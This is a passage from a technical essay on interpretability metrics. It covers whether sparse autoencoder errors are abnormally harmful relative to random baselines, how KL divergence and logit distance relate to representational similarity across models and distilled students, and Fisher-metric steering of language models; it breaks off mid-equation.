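Researchers often judge a perturbation by comparing its effect with that of a random perturbation of the same length. In 2024, this comparison made the errors of sparse autoencoders look abnormally harmful. Much of the abnormality disappeared when the random directions were chosen differently, even with the same model and measure of output change.

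A sparse autoencoder approximates a hidden state h as a sum of a few learned directions. Its encoder turns h into a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each direction by the corresponding number and adds the results to a constant vector to give a reconstruction ĥ. Researchers call the directions features, hoping that each represents something the model uses, and call the average number of nonzero entries L0. Standard training minimises the squared error ‖ĥ − h‖² while keeping L0 low. The reconstruction is never exact, so an error ĥ − h remains.

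### Reconstruction errors and random noise

Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, studied autoencoders for the residual stream of GPT-2-small, each with 32 times as many features as the hidden state has dimensions. Using two million tokens of text, Gurnee replaced the hidden states at one layer either with their reconstructions or with random points at the same Euclidean distance from the originals, with all directions equally likely. The reconstructions produced 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as the random points did, depending on the layer.

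The reconstructions were shorter than the original hidden states, but this did not explain the gap. Changing only the length of a hidden state had almost no effect on the output, and rescaling the reconstruction to the original hidden state's length slightly increased the divergence. The gap might also have arisen because reconstruction errors at many positions reinforce each other while random errors cancel out, so Gurnee repeated the test at a single position. The reconstruction still changed the prediction there more than twice as much as the random point did.

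Gurnee called the errors pathological because training treats all errors of equal length as equally bad, yet the autoencoders consistently made errors in unusually harmful directions. Reducing the squared error further might therefore not make reconstructions more faithful to the model. But many reconstructions had about the same effect as random points, while many others were far worse. For autoencoders trained on the outputs of attention layers, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

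One explanation Gurnee suggested was that the random points were a poor baseline. If hidden states occupy 500 of 1,000 dimensions and the other 500 don't affect the output, half the squared length of a random step has no effect. For small steps, it therefore causes half the KL divergence of an equally long step within the occupied dimensions. For this effect alone to produce a ratio of 4.5 in GPT-2-small, errors would have to be spread evenly over about 170 of the 768 dimensions, with the others having no effect on the output. That is plausible because a small number of directions dominate the pullback metric.

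A commenter on Gurnee's post suggested that the large effect might even be a good sign. If later layers suppress small changes in each feature, as the theory behind stable regions predicts, an error made up of slightly wrong amounts of real features would affect the output more than a random step. Gurnee found the argument reasonable but replied that every reconstruction should then have an unusually large effect, whereas the actual effects varied widely.

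### A baseline that resembles real hidden states

Lee and Heimersheim repeated the comparison with the kind of random direction they had used in their plateau experiments. They took the difference between two unrelated vectors and rescaled it to the length of the reconstruction error. In one version, both vectors came from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real hidden states, and in the other, both were real hidden states.

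Lee and Heimersheim reproduced Gurnee's gap when they used directions chosen uniformly at random. With their new baselines, the average KL divergence was generally much closer to that of the reconstructions. At layer 6 the two were nearly equal for autoencoders with different values of L0. At other layers the reconstructions sometimes had a lower divergence than the baseline and sometimes a higher one, and Lee and Heimersheim did not explain this variation. Their results show that reconstruction errors are not unusually harmful compared with ordinary variation in hidden states, at least on average and in this model.

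The new baseline may be too mild because its random directions exclude the original hidden state. Lee and Heimersheim excluded it, arguing that reconstruction errors do not necessarily involve it. But an autoencoder that omits an active feature subtracts part of the original hidden state. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* found that a linear function of the hidden state can predict about half of the error vector. A baseline that also removed part of the original hidden state might change the output more, which would make the reconstructions look even better by comparison.

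Matching the covariance can also go wrong when one direction dominates it. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction accounted for 97% of the variance in a middle layer of GPT-2. The cause is massive activations, extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions. If Lee and Heimersheim's covariance included those positions, their random steps would have pointed mostly in that direction. The baseline made from real hidden states gave similar results, which is reassuring because most of its pairs would avoid the affected positions.

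### Choosing which lengths and directions are equal

The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion, as a two-dimensional example shows. Suppose hidden states have a variance of 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and a step of length one has a squared Fisher length of 0.09 along the first and 0.01 along the second. An autoencoder's errors have an average squared length of 1, with 0.8 along the first axis and 0.2 along the second. Their average KL divergence is therefore about ½(0.8 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.01), or 0.037 nats.

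| Length held equal, on average | Directions of the random steps | KL of random steps (nats) | KL of errors divided by KL of random steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | All equally likely | 0.025 | 1.5 |
| Euclidean | Distributed like hidden states | 0.041 | 0.9 |
| Relative to the variance of hidden states | All equally likely | 0.013 | 2.8 |

The third row divides each squared coordinate by the variance along its axis before adding them up. By this measure, a uniformly random step is larger than an error of the same Euclidean length, because half of the random step's squared length lies along the axis where hidden states vary little. Shortening the random steps to compensate for this difference makes the errors look worse by comparison.

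For small perturbations δ, the average KL divergence is ½ tr(GS), where G is the pullback Fisher metric and S is the average of δδᵀ. The average squared Euclidean length is tr(S). Two sets of perturbations can have the same tr(S) but different S, so their effects can be very different. Researchers who compare a perturbation with a random one therefore need to specify which length they hold equal and how they choose the random directions.

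The right comparison depends on the question. Comparing errors with perturbations in uniform directions tests whether errors are more harmful than noise spread evenly over all dimensions, while using directions that follow the covariance tests whether errors are more harmful than the usual differences between hidden states. Matching perturbations by Fisher length would make the question trivial, because small steps of equal Fisher length have the same effect by definition.

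### Feature directions and synthetic hidden states

The baseline also affects whether an autoencoder's features seem important to the model. Lee and Heimersheim moved hidden states along the directions of features that were inactive in the text. Every type of feature they tested changed the output more than a uniformly random direction did. Some changed it more than the covariance-matched baseline did and others less, depending on the type of autoencoder and its L0.

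Features from autoencoders with lower L0 had larger effects. An autoencoder that can use only a few features at a time may learn ones that matter more to the model's computation. But in a longer write-up of the experiments, Daniel Lee (2024) notes that these features might just be more aligned with the directions in which hidden states vary most. A larger effect therefore doesn't prove that an autoencoder has found the model's own features.

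Giglemiani and colleagues tested whether combinations of features behave like real hidden states. They built synthetic hidden states in three ways:

- The simplest method chose features at random and gave them the same strengths as the active features in a real hidden state.
- A second method replaced each active feature with one that was active about equally often.
- The most elaborate method also reproduced the angles between the strongest feature and the others.

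They then moved real hidden states towards these synthetic ones and recorded where the final layer changed fastest. The average distance to that point was 24.8 for the second method and 21.7 for the third, compared with 20.6 for real targets and 26.2 for random ones. The simplest method performed worse than the second. Real hidden states therefore seem to contain particular combinations of features rather than arbitrary ones.

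Part of the difference between the second and third methods came from how Giglemiani and colleagues measured distance. The second method's targets were further from the starting points, which delayed the fastest change. The gap narrowed when the researchers measured progress as a fraction of the distance to the target. They also chose the third method's strongest feature to reproduce the typical angle between real hidden states, so some of that method's advantage may come from placing targets at a realistic distance.

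### Scoring reconstructions by output change

Euclidean scores can be misleading even without a random baseline. Variance explained compares the squared error with the total variance of the hidden states. If one direction holds a share w of the variance and the autoencoder reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

unexplained share of all variance ≈ (1 − w) × unexplained share in the other directions.

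For Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders that explained 99.96% of the total variance but left unexplained 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. They then removed that direction before training and added it back exactly to the reconstruction. It has to be added back because removing massive activations can severely damage a model. This method reduced the error in the other directions by up to 33.9% and the harm to the model's predictions by up to 44%.

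Scores based on the output also need a reference point. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) scores KL divergence in the same way as loss recovered, relative to the damage from replacing the hidden state with zeros. That damage is usually very large, so high scores are easy to reach. If zeros cause a KL divergence of 8 nats, reconstructions that cause 0.2 and 0.4 nats score 97.5% and 95%, although the second does twice as much harm.

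KL divergence can also be high when prediction loss is low. *ScopeSAE* (2026) describes an autoencoder that discards parts of the hidden state irrelevant to the prediction. Its reconstructions gave more probability to the correct next token, but their KL divergence from the original model was about 4.5 times that of a standard autoencoder, and their squared error was nearly twice as large. *ScopeSAE* attributes the larger squared error to the discarded parts and the larger KL divergence to sharper predictions, and treats neither as a sign of poor reconstruction. That is reasonable if the aim is to predict text well, but if the aim is to explain the original model, even a change that improves its predictions is an error.

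### Training on output change

In 2024, Braun and colleagues introduced end-to-end autoencoders, which are trained to preserve the model's output. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the basic version, which replaces the squared error with the KL divergence between the output distributions with and without the reconstruction. Every training step then requires running the rest of the model and backpropagating through it.

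Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found a cheaper method. Karvonen first trained autoencoders on squared error as usual, then used

½(‖ĥ − h‖² + α KL)

for the last 25 million tokens, continually adjusting α so that the two terms had equal weight. On Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, this reduced the extra prediction loss caused by the reconstructions by 20–50%, about as much as full end-to-end training. A rank-two adjustment to the autoencoder, which is a very restricted change to its weights, achieved more than half of the benefit. Much of the harm from training on squared error therefore seems to have a simple, systematic cause. This fits Gurnee's observation that errors of a given length were not randomly directed.

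Better outputs did not consistently make features more useful. On SAEBench, autoencoders of one standard design got better at isolating concepts in single features and at changing one attribute of a concept without affecting others, but worse at removing misleading correlations from a classifier.

Lee and Heimersheim had expected end-to-end features to have especially large effects on the output, since training rewards preserving it. At an L0 of about 30, features from the basic end-to-end version had the smallest effects of the three types tested. The comparison is not entirely fair, because end-to-end autoencoders preserve more of the model's performance at the same L0. Their reconstruction errors were also unusual. When the researchers lengthened them, the KL divergence stayed low until a length of about 50 and then rose sharply. For comparison, two real hidden states at that layer were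 about 82 apart on average. Lee suggests that the autoencoders may keep KL divergence low by placing reconstructions outside the region that hidden states normally occupy.

An intermediate option would be to minimise the squared Fisher length of the error instead of its Euclidean length. *The Geometric Wall* proposes, as future work, using the geometry of predictions in the training objective.

A result from Picozzi might seem to support that option, but it concerns a different metric. Picozzi added artificial features with known directions to hidden states from Pythia-410M and tested whether autoencoders could find them. The average absolute cosine similarity between the planted features and their matched learned directions rose from 0.167 to 0.480 when Picozzi multiplied the decoder's updates by

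(E[aaᵀ] + εI)⁻¹,

where a is the list of feature strengths, E is the average over the data and ε is a small constant. This matrix depends on how often and how strongly the autoencoder's features are active. It does not involve the language model's output distribution or the Jacobian of its later layers.

The improvement probably comes from helping rare features learn. Ordinary training updates a feature's direction only when the feature is active, so rare features learn slowly. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) proves that a Fisher correction can give rare and common features the same local learning rate. In Picozzi's experiment, which consisted of three training runs in one configuration, the share of features that were ever active rose from 21.8% to 62.3%. This result supports a better way of training the decoder, but it is not evidence for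 measuring reconstruction errors by their effect on the language model's output.

### Information that the output does not reveal

The main objection to scoring by output change is that an autoencoder could discard information the model will need later. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to switch to French if the conversation turns to Paris. A reconstruction could lose this instruction without changing the next token, or any later token if nobody mentions Paris. Squared error would penalise the omission, but only slightly if the instruction accounts for little of the variance.

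Measuring KL divergence over more of the text catches some of these errors. Gurnee's single-position test replaced one hidden state and measured the effect over the next 16 tokens, and the gap between reconstructions and random points persisted. But no test of this kind can detect the loss of information that the model never needs for the sampled text.

A better average score can also hide worse performance on a particular task. In *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, Deshpande (2026) compared pairs of autoencoders for GPT-2-small with nearly equal squared error. One member of each pair was also trained to preserve what linear probes could read from the hidden states. On ordinary web text, its reconstructions caused 1–3% less KL divergence than the other's. But on prompts that require choosing the correct one of two names, the model's accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower with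 those reconstructions. Neither autoencoder was trained on KL divergence, so the experiment does not show that such training causes this problem.

Deshpande's objective may also help preserve information that does not yet affect the output. It penalises differences between the predictions of new probes fitted to the original and reconstructed hidden states, whether or not the information affects the next token. In three pairs of autoencoders, it reduced these differences by about 11% without increasing the squared error. However, a new probe can adapt to changes in the hidden state, while the model's later layers are fixed, so a researcher may still be able to read information that the model can no longer use.

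Training on output change can also hide errors when several replacements compensate for each other. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) checks for this in transcoders, networks that imitate a model's feed-forward blocks. It tests them by replacing one block at a time, by replacing all blocks but giving each its original input, and by replacing all blocks and letting their errors accumulate. Transcoders that reproduced every block's computation exactly would perform about equally well in all three tests. Transcoders that performed well only when their errors accumulated would probably be reaching the right output through a different computation from the original model's.

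## Do similar outputs imply similar representations?

A transcoder or a separately trained model can reach the right output through a different computation from the original model's. If two models give identical next-token probabilities for every text, a probe built for one model's final hidden states should work on the other's after a suitable conversion. Closeness in KL divergence does not guarantee this, even if the probabilities are nearly the same for every text.

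### Models with identical outputs

The main result is the linear identifiability theorem, which Roeder, Metz and Kingma, among others, established around 2020. Suppose two models share a vocabulary and have M-dimensional final hidden states, h₁(x) and h₂(x) for an input x, after normalisation. If both models give the same output distribution for every input, and model 1 satisfies a diversity condition, there is an invertible matrix A such that

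h₁(x) = A h₂(x) for every x.

The proof uses the log-odds of one token against another, which equal the dot product of the hidden state with the difference between the two tokens' unembedding vectors. In the earlier toy model, these vectors are (1, 0) for "quiet", (0, 1) for "dark" and (0, 0) for "old", so the log-odds of "quiet" and "dark" against "old" are the two coordinates of the hidden state. If model 2's vectors for the same tokens are (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 0), its hidden state (a, b) gives log-odds of 2a and a + b. If the outputs match, model 1's hidden state must be (2a, a + b), so A has rows (2, 0) and (1, 1).

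The diversity condition ensures that there are enough such equations. Nielsen and colleagues require the differences between unembedding vectors to span all M dimensions, and likewise the differences between hidden states for different inputs. If "dark" were at (2, 0) in model 1, the second coordinate would not affect any probability, so it could not be determined from the outputs. The condition requires more than M tokens. Language models easily have enough (GPT-2-small, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and 768 dimensions), but an image classifier with ten classes may not.

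Even identical outputs do not fix Euclidean distances, since A can stretch some directions more than others.

The theorem does not apply to earlier layers, because logits are not a linear function of those hidden states. One network might represent an input as (a, b) at some layer and compute (a³, b) at the next, while another already has (a³, b) at the earlier layer. The two networks could give the same output on every input even though no linear map relates their representations at that earlier layer. Nielsen and colleagues describe identifiability for intermediate layers as an open problem.

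### Models with nearly identical outputs

Nielsen and colleagues prove by construction that closeness in KL divergence is not enough. A simple version needs only two dimensions and four tokens.

Model 1 has unembedding vectors of length ρ, with "red" at (ρ, 0), "green" at (0, ρ), "blue" at (−ρ, 0) and "black" at (0, −ρ). Its inputs fall into four equally common clusters, one for each token. Each cluster's hidden state has length one and points in the same direction as its token's unembedding vector. Model 2 is the same except that "blue" and "black" swap unembedding vectors and their clusters swap hidden states. Both models therefore predict the same token with the same probability for every input.

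No linear map takes one model's hidden states to the other's. The red and green clusters are at (1, 0) and (0, 1) in both models. A linear map that leaves these two vectors in place must leave every other vector in place too, so it cannot move the blue cluster from (−1, 0) to (0, −1).

The outputs do differ slightly. For an input in the blue cluster, the logits of red, green, blue and black are −ρ, 0, ρ and 0 in model 1, and 0, −ρ, ρ and 0 in model 2. The only difference is whether "red" or "green" is the least likely token. Lengthening the unembedding vectors while keeping the hidden states fixed makes this difference contribute almost nothing to the KL divergence.

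| Length ρ | Probability of top token | KL divergence (nats) | Logit distance | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.907 | 0.13 | 4.2 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.995 | 0.015 | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 0.99999 | 0.00007 | 17.0 | 0.5 |

KL divergence weights each token's difference in log-probability by the token's probability. As ρ grows, these differences grow proportionally, but the probabilities of the unlikely tokens shrink exponentially. The rearrangement therefore has little effect on KL divergence when the model is confident. Logit distance weights all tokens equally, so it increases with ρ.

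The last column uses canonical correlation analysis, a standard test of whether two sets of vectors are linearly related. It finds the weighted sum of model 1's coordinates and the weighted sum of model 2's coordinates that correlate most strongly across inputs. It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until it has used every dimension. The average of these correlations is 1 only if a linear map, possibly with a constant shift, relates the two sets exactly. In the example, the sum of the two coordinates is identical in both models, so its correlation between the models is 1, while the correlation for the difference between the coordinates is 0.

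Nielsen and colleagues also simulated a pair of models whose mean canonical correlation never exceeded 0.001. Increasing the length of the unembedding vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence between their outputs from 0.89 to 0.0001 nats without making the hidden states any more similar.

The same construction applies to training loss. If every input has exactly one correct label, both models can have a loss arbitrarily close to zero even though no linear map relates their hidden states. The construction works less well for ordinary text, because several next tokens are often plausible and KL divergence constrains their relative logits. But most of the vocabulary has negligible probability in any given context, so the hidden states can still differ considerably. The proof shows that such pairs of models exist, but it doesn't show that training produces them.

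### Evidence from trained classifiers

To see whether trained networks differ in this way, Nielsen and colleagues repeatedly trained a CIFAR-10 image classifier with two-dimensional final hidden states. Each class formed a cluster, but some clusters had different neighbors in different runs. In one run, trucks were between automobiles and ships, while in another they were between automobiles and horses. The two networks had similar test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55.

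The two networks performed similarly with different representations, but their outputs were not similar. The KL divergence between their outputs was about 1.1 nats in each direction, nearly as large as their losses.

The result also depends heavily on using two dimensions. Ten clusters around a circle can be in many different orders, and usually no linear map converts one order into another. In nine or more dimensions, the centres of ten clusters can be affinely independent, in which case a linear map plus a shift can turn one such arrangement into any other. Rearranging the clusters would then not lower the canonical correlation much. A language model has many more tokens than dimensions, so the problem could still arise in one.

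In another experiment, Nielsen and colleagues trained small networks to classify points in a plane by their angle, using twenty random starts for each width and keeping the networks with over 90% accuracy. They compared the networks using a new distance based on differences in log-probability, scaled by how much the log-probabilities vary. Wider networks had closer outputs by this measure and more similar hidden states. Better fit may account for part of the effect, since with six classes, all twenty of the widest networks passed the accuracy threshold, compared with sixteen of the narrowest.

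They also prove that if this distance is ε, a measure of dissimilarity between the hidden states is at most 2Mε. The measure is zero for a perfect match and one for no match, so the bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M). This threshold is 0.25 for the CIFAR-10 networks, whose distance was about 1.55, and about 0.00065 for a model with GPT-2-small's 768 dimensions.

### A guarantee from logit distance

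*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* proves a simpler guarantee. For two models, it defines logit distance as the root mean square, over inputs, of the distance between their mean-centred logits. This treats as a comparison between models the same quantity that gave a fixed metric within one model. The guarantee is

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − (logit distance)²/(Mμ),

where μ is the variance of model 1's logits in the direction in which they vary least, among the M directions in which they vary at all. This variance matters because canonical correlation gives equal weight to every direction. A small difference in logits can completely scramble a direction that the model hardly uses.

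In the four-token example, the squared logit distance is 2ρ², μ is ρ² and M is 2, so for any value of ρ the formula guarantees only that the correlation is at least zero. The fall in KL divergence therefore never creates a false guarantee.

In a language model with thousands of dimensions, a single direction with very little variance could make the bound useless. A finer version of the result is

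Σ (1 − cᵢ²) μᵢ ≤ (logit distance)²,

where the cᵢ are the canonical correlations of the unembedding vectors and the μᵢ are closely related to the logit variances, both in decreasing order. One weak direction then has little influence on the total. This version also applies to models with different numbers of dimensions.

### Why small KL divergence is not enough in practice

KL divergence is at most a quarter of the squared logit distance, as it was for a step within one model, but a bound in the other direction requires an extra assumption. If both models give every token a probability of at least τ, where τ is below ⅓, then *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* proves that

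(logit distance)² ≤ (4 (ln τ)²/τ) × KL.

The factor in brackets is very large for realistic values of τ. The table below assumes a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Its last column gives the KL divergence that would guarantee a root-mean-square difference of at most 1 per logit. Changing one logit by 1 changes that token's odds by a factor of about 2.7.

| Minimum probability τ | Factor | KL divergence needed (nats) |
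|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 23 million | 0.002 |
| 0.000001 | 760 million | 0.00007 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 21 trillion | 0.000000002 |

Only a uniform prediction could achieve the minimum in the top row. A minimum of 10⁻¹⁰ is more realistic, because a token reaches it when its logit is 23 below that of a nearly certain token. Real models are not nearly close enough for the guarantee to apply. Picozzi measured ten pairs of language models, each pair sharing a tokenizer (the rules that split text into tokens). The results imply lower bounds on the typical KL divergence that range from 0.09 to 0.58 nats. Even 0.09 nats is tens of millions of times too large for the last row.

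A better proof could not tighten the bound much. Suppose one model gives an event a probability of two in a million and another gives it one in a million. Their log-odds differ by 0.69, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0000004 nats. Any general bound must therefore include a factor of roughly 1/τ. This also holds for a symmetric version of KL divergence.

### Training a student to copy a teacher

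In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's output distribution, usually by minimising KL divergence. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* compares this objective with minimising the squared or absolute differences between the two models' logits. The experiments used artificial points on spirals with seven labels, CIFAR-100 photographs with 100 labels, and SUB, a set of generated images of 33 bird species. Each of five teachers had five students per objective.

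| Data | Student trained on | Label accuracy | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spirals | KL divergence | 0.999 | 0.58 |
| Spirals | Squared logit differences | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100 | KL divergence | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-100 | Squared logit differences | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| SUB | KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| SUB | Squared logit differences | 0.92 | 0.99 |

Training on absolute differences gave almost the same accuracies and correlations as training on squared differences. In each case, students with similar accuracy differed greatly in how similar they were to their teachers.

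The bird images also had labels for 33 visual attributes, such as the colour of the crest. The researchers trained the teachers so that linear probes could read these attributes from the hidden states, and the probes were 92% accurate. Probes on the students trained on logits were 72–75% accurate, but probes on the students trained on KL divergence were only 6% accurate, barely better than the 3% expected from guessing. A student can therefore match its teacher at naming species while losing nearly all of the teacher's linearly readable information about attributes. A further theorem explains why logit matching helps. If a probe works on the teacher, the error of the best probe on the student is at most proportional to the squared logit distance.

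Canonical correlation can miss differences between models because it compares their hidden states and unembedding vectors separately. Doubling every unembedding vector would make a model more confident while leaving both correlations at 1. The researchers therefore also computed the matrix A from the unembedding vectors, used it to convert the student's hidden states into the teacher's, and measured the remaining error. On the bird images, this error was 3,100 for KL training, 10 for training on absolute logit differences and 1.6 for training on squared logit differences.

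These results are good evidence for logit matching as a training method, but weaker evidence for the theory. On the spirals and the bird images, the students trained on logits were also closer to their teachers in KL divergence than the students trained to minimise that divergence. The KL students' hidden states may therefore differ from their teachers' partly because their training was less successful. A cleaner test would compare students with equal KL divergence from the teacher but different logit distances.

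Logit matching can be a disadvantage when the student is small. For one bird-image teacher with ten-dimensional hidden states, students trained on KL divergence needed three dimensions to match the teacher's label accuracy, while students trained on logits needed six. The extra dimensions were probably necessary to reproduce the logits of unlikely species. If those logits are mostly noise, the student is using the extra dimensions to fit noise. The experiments do not include language models, whose large vocabularies would make unlikely tokens a much bigger part of the logit-matching objective.

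### Agreement between ten language models

Picozzi found that the similarities between contexts agree quite closely across independently trained language models. The ten models ranged from 70 million to 7 billion parameters and used four tokenizers between them. Some were transformers, while others were state-space or recurrent models, which carry information forward in a running summary instead of attending to earlier positions.

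For each model, Picozzi calculated the Fisher–Rao distance between the output distributions for every pair among 200 sentence openings from Wikipedia. The rank correlation between two models' lists of distances measures how much the models agree on which openings are closer together. Each distance is between two outputs of the same model, so the models do not need a common vocabulary. Picozzi repeated the comparison with cosine distances between hidden states.

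| What is compared | Mean rank agreement |
|---|---|
| Output distributions | 0.88 |
| Hidden states in a middle layer | 0.62 |
| Hidden states in the last layer | 0.61 |

In all 29 pairs of models from different families with different tokenizers, the models' outputs agreed more than their hidden states did. At least 98% of the output agreement remained after accounting for similarities in spelling or for the predictions of a simple model of word sequences. Converting every output into a distribution over the next byte gave an agreement of 0.91 across tokenizers.

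The models' outputs probably agree strongly because all the models learn to approximate the same distribution, that of the next token in human text. Picozzi tested this with pairs of small artificial languages that had identical token frequencies but different rules. Models with different architectures produced nearly the same output distances when trained on the same language, and changing the language changed the distances as expected. The agreement between architectures is not very surprising, because Picozzi required the models to predict their language accurately, so their outputs could not differ much.

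The comparison is consistent with the counterexamples because rank agreement and KL divergence measure different things. In the four-token example with ρ = 12, the KL divergence between the models is 0.00007 nats, but their rank agreement is −0.5. The token furthest from red is blue in model 1 and black in model 2. This order depends on output distances of 3.13 and 3.14, so a tiny change in probabilities is enough to reverse it.

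Rank agreement about which contexts are alike can also be high when two models' outputs differ considerably. For the ten pairs of models with a shared tokenizer, rank agreement was between 0.76 and 0.83, but the median distance between two models' predictions for the same context, ‖√p − √q‖, was between 0.30 and 0.71, out of a maximum of 1.41.

The agreement of 0.88 also doesn't rule out hidden rearrangements like the one in the counterexample. In ordinary text, the overlap between two output distributions comes mostly from tokens that are plausible in both contexts, so a rearrangement that affected only very unlikely tokens would hardly change the Fisher–Rao distances.

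The lower figures for hidden states are also hard to interpret. An invertible linear map can change cosine distances without changing any output, so two models whose last layers were related by such a map could still have a rank agreement of 0.61. Canonical correlation would better test whether the last layers are linearly related. At the middle layer, even identical outputs would not guarantee a linear relationship.

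### Using a probe on a model that behaves alike

A developer may want to use a probe built for one model on a smaller model that gives similar answers. Similar accuracy or a small KL divergence does not ensure that the probe will work after a linear conversion. A small logit distance is much better evidence for a probe on the final hidden state, but computing it requires the probabilities of all tokens, not only the few most likely ones. There is no comparable guarantee for a probe on an earlier layer, so the developer has to test the converted probe on labelled examples from the new model.

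A probe that uses only outputs may transfer more easily. Picozzi described each prompt by its Fisher–Rao distances to a fixed set of reference prompts, then trained a classifier on these distances to sort prompts into eight categories of meaning. The classifier was 72% accurate on the model it was trained on and 66% accurate on other models, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The bird attributes are a harder case, because two students can name the species equally well when only one preserves the attributes in a form that a linear probe can decode.

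## Do output-based metrics make interventions more precise?

A developer with a working probe may want to change the concept it detects, for instance to make a feminine word more likely without altering the rest of the prediction. The pullback Fisher metric G seems well suited to this because it estimates how much each possible step would change the output. Three 2026 studies used output-based metrics to choose steering directions, and all three found fewer side effects than with Euclidean steering. Their estimates of the benefit range from about 1.3-fold to several hundredfold, partly because they measured side effects differently and made changes of very different sizes.

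### The least disruptive step

Let the concept score be a number calculated from the hidden state, such as the log-odds of "mother" against "father", and let q be its gradient at the starting point. A small step δ changes the score by qᵀδ. To raise the score by r at the lowest cost, minimise ½δᵀMδ subject to qᵀδ = r, where M is the matrix that defines squared length. At the minimum, the gradient of the cost, Mδ, must be a multiple of q. Otherwise a small change to δ could lower the cost and leave qᵀδ the same. Therefore

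δ = r M⁻¹q / (qᵀM⁻¹q).

With Euclidean length, M is the identity and the step is rq/‖q‖², which points along the gradient. With M = G, the step points along G⁻¹q, which gives more weight to directions that have little effect on the output. This step usually has a greater Euclidean length, but to second order it causes the least KL divergence of any step with the same effect on the score.

This example adapts one from Park and colleagues. A model gives "father" a probability of 0.6, "mother" 0.2 and "friend" 0.2 after "He is my". We want to change the odds of "mother" against "father" from 1:3 to 3:1 without changing the probability of "friend". The final hidden state is (−1.10, 0), and the unembedding vectors for "father", "mother" and "friend" are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) respectively. The score is the first coordinate of the hidden state, and it has to rise by 2.20. Its gradient is the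 probe β = (1, 0). At the final layer G equals H, whose rows at the starting point are (0.24, 0.12) and (0.12, 0.16), so H⁻¹β points along (1, −0.75).

| Method | Change in hidden state | father | mother | friend | Total KL (nats) | KL for "friend" against the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean step | (2.20, 0) | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| One step using H at the start | (2.20, −1.65) | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
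| Many small steps, recomputing H | (2.20, −1.10) | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0 |

The Euclidean step raises the logit of "friend" as much as that of "mother", so the probability of "friend" more than doubles. A single step using H overcorrects, because H changes along the way. Small steps leave the probability of "friend" unchanged.

A fixed metric can also do well here. The matrix C⁻¹ from the causal inner product gives the direction (1, −0.5), and one step in that direction reaches the last row. This is partly luck, because the target odds mirror the starting odds. If the target were even odds, moving in the same direction would leave "friend" at 0.22.

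### Adding a probe to a hidden state

The Euclidean step, a common way to steer, adds a multiple of the probe to the hidden state. Park and colleagues argue that this mixes two kinds of mathematical object. A step is a displacement between hidden states, while a probe is a rule for turning a hidden state into a number, so they transform differently under a change of coordinates.

Unembedding vectors are the same kind of object as probes, because they also turn a hidden state into a number, the logit. So is their average under the current prediction, which gives the dual coordinates φ(h). Dual steering therefore adds the probe to the dual coordinates:

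φ(h′) = φ(h) + tβ.

In the example, φ moves from (0.4, 0.2) to (0.8, 0.2), straight along β, while the hidden state moves at an angle to it.

Park and colleagues prove that, among all final hidden states with a given probe reading, the one that minimises KL(original‖new) lies on this dual line. As a function of h′, the divergence is A(h′) − φ(h)ᵀh′ plus a constant, so its gradient is φ(h′) − φ(h). At the minimum, this gradient is orthogonal to every direction that leaves the probe reading unchanged, so it is a multiple of β.

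To extend the result to off-target change, they divide the vocabulary into pairs such as "father" and "mother" and neutral words such as "friend". They assume that the probability of a paired word is the probability of its pair multiplied by the probability of its gender, with the same gender probabilities for every pair. The KL divergence then splits into

(total probability of the pairs before steering) × (KL for gender) + (KL for everything else).

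If the probe reading determines the gender probabilities, the first term is the same for every hidden state with the required reading. Minimising the total therefore minimises the second term. In the example, the first term is 0.8 × 0.55, or 0.44 nats, for every method in the table.

The factorisation assumption requires "uncle" and "aunt" to have the same odds as "father" and "mother". The theorem needs this to hold at every hidden state with a given nonzero probe reading, so the difference between the two unembedding vectors must be exactly the same in every pair. Real word pairs satisfy this only roughly. Park and colleagues accept that the assumption may fail, but argue that the two methods would still differ in how they move probability between the pairs and unrelated words.

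The assumption about the probe failed in the paper's own tests. At the same probe reading, dual steering usually produced a lower concept probability than natural contexts did, so the reading did not fully determine that probability.

The difference between the average hidden states of two groups of contexts is a displacement, so adding it to a hidden state involves no mismatch. Park and colleagues argue that this can still cause side effects. Straight lines between hidden states are associated with the reverse divergence, KL(new‖original). When that divergence splits in the same way, the multiplier on the gender term is the total probability of the pairs after steering rather than before. Shifting probability from the pairs to neutral words shrinks this term, so minimising the reverse divergence tends to encourage this leakage.

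### Regularisation when the model is confident

Dual coordinates must stay within the region that the unembedding vectors enclose. In the example, adding more than 0.6β to φ would require a negative probability for "father". Park and colleagues therefore follow the dual line in small steps, solving HΔh = εβ for each step Δh.

This equation has no solution if β has a component in a direction where H has no variance. When a prediction is confident, H has almost no variance in most directions. For example, if only "father" and "uncle" have appreciable probability, H measures almost no variation except along the line between those two words, so it gives little information about how to move from "father" to "mother".

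The remedy is to add a small constant α to the diagonal of H, solve

(H + αI)v = β,

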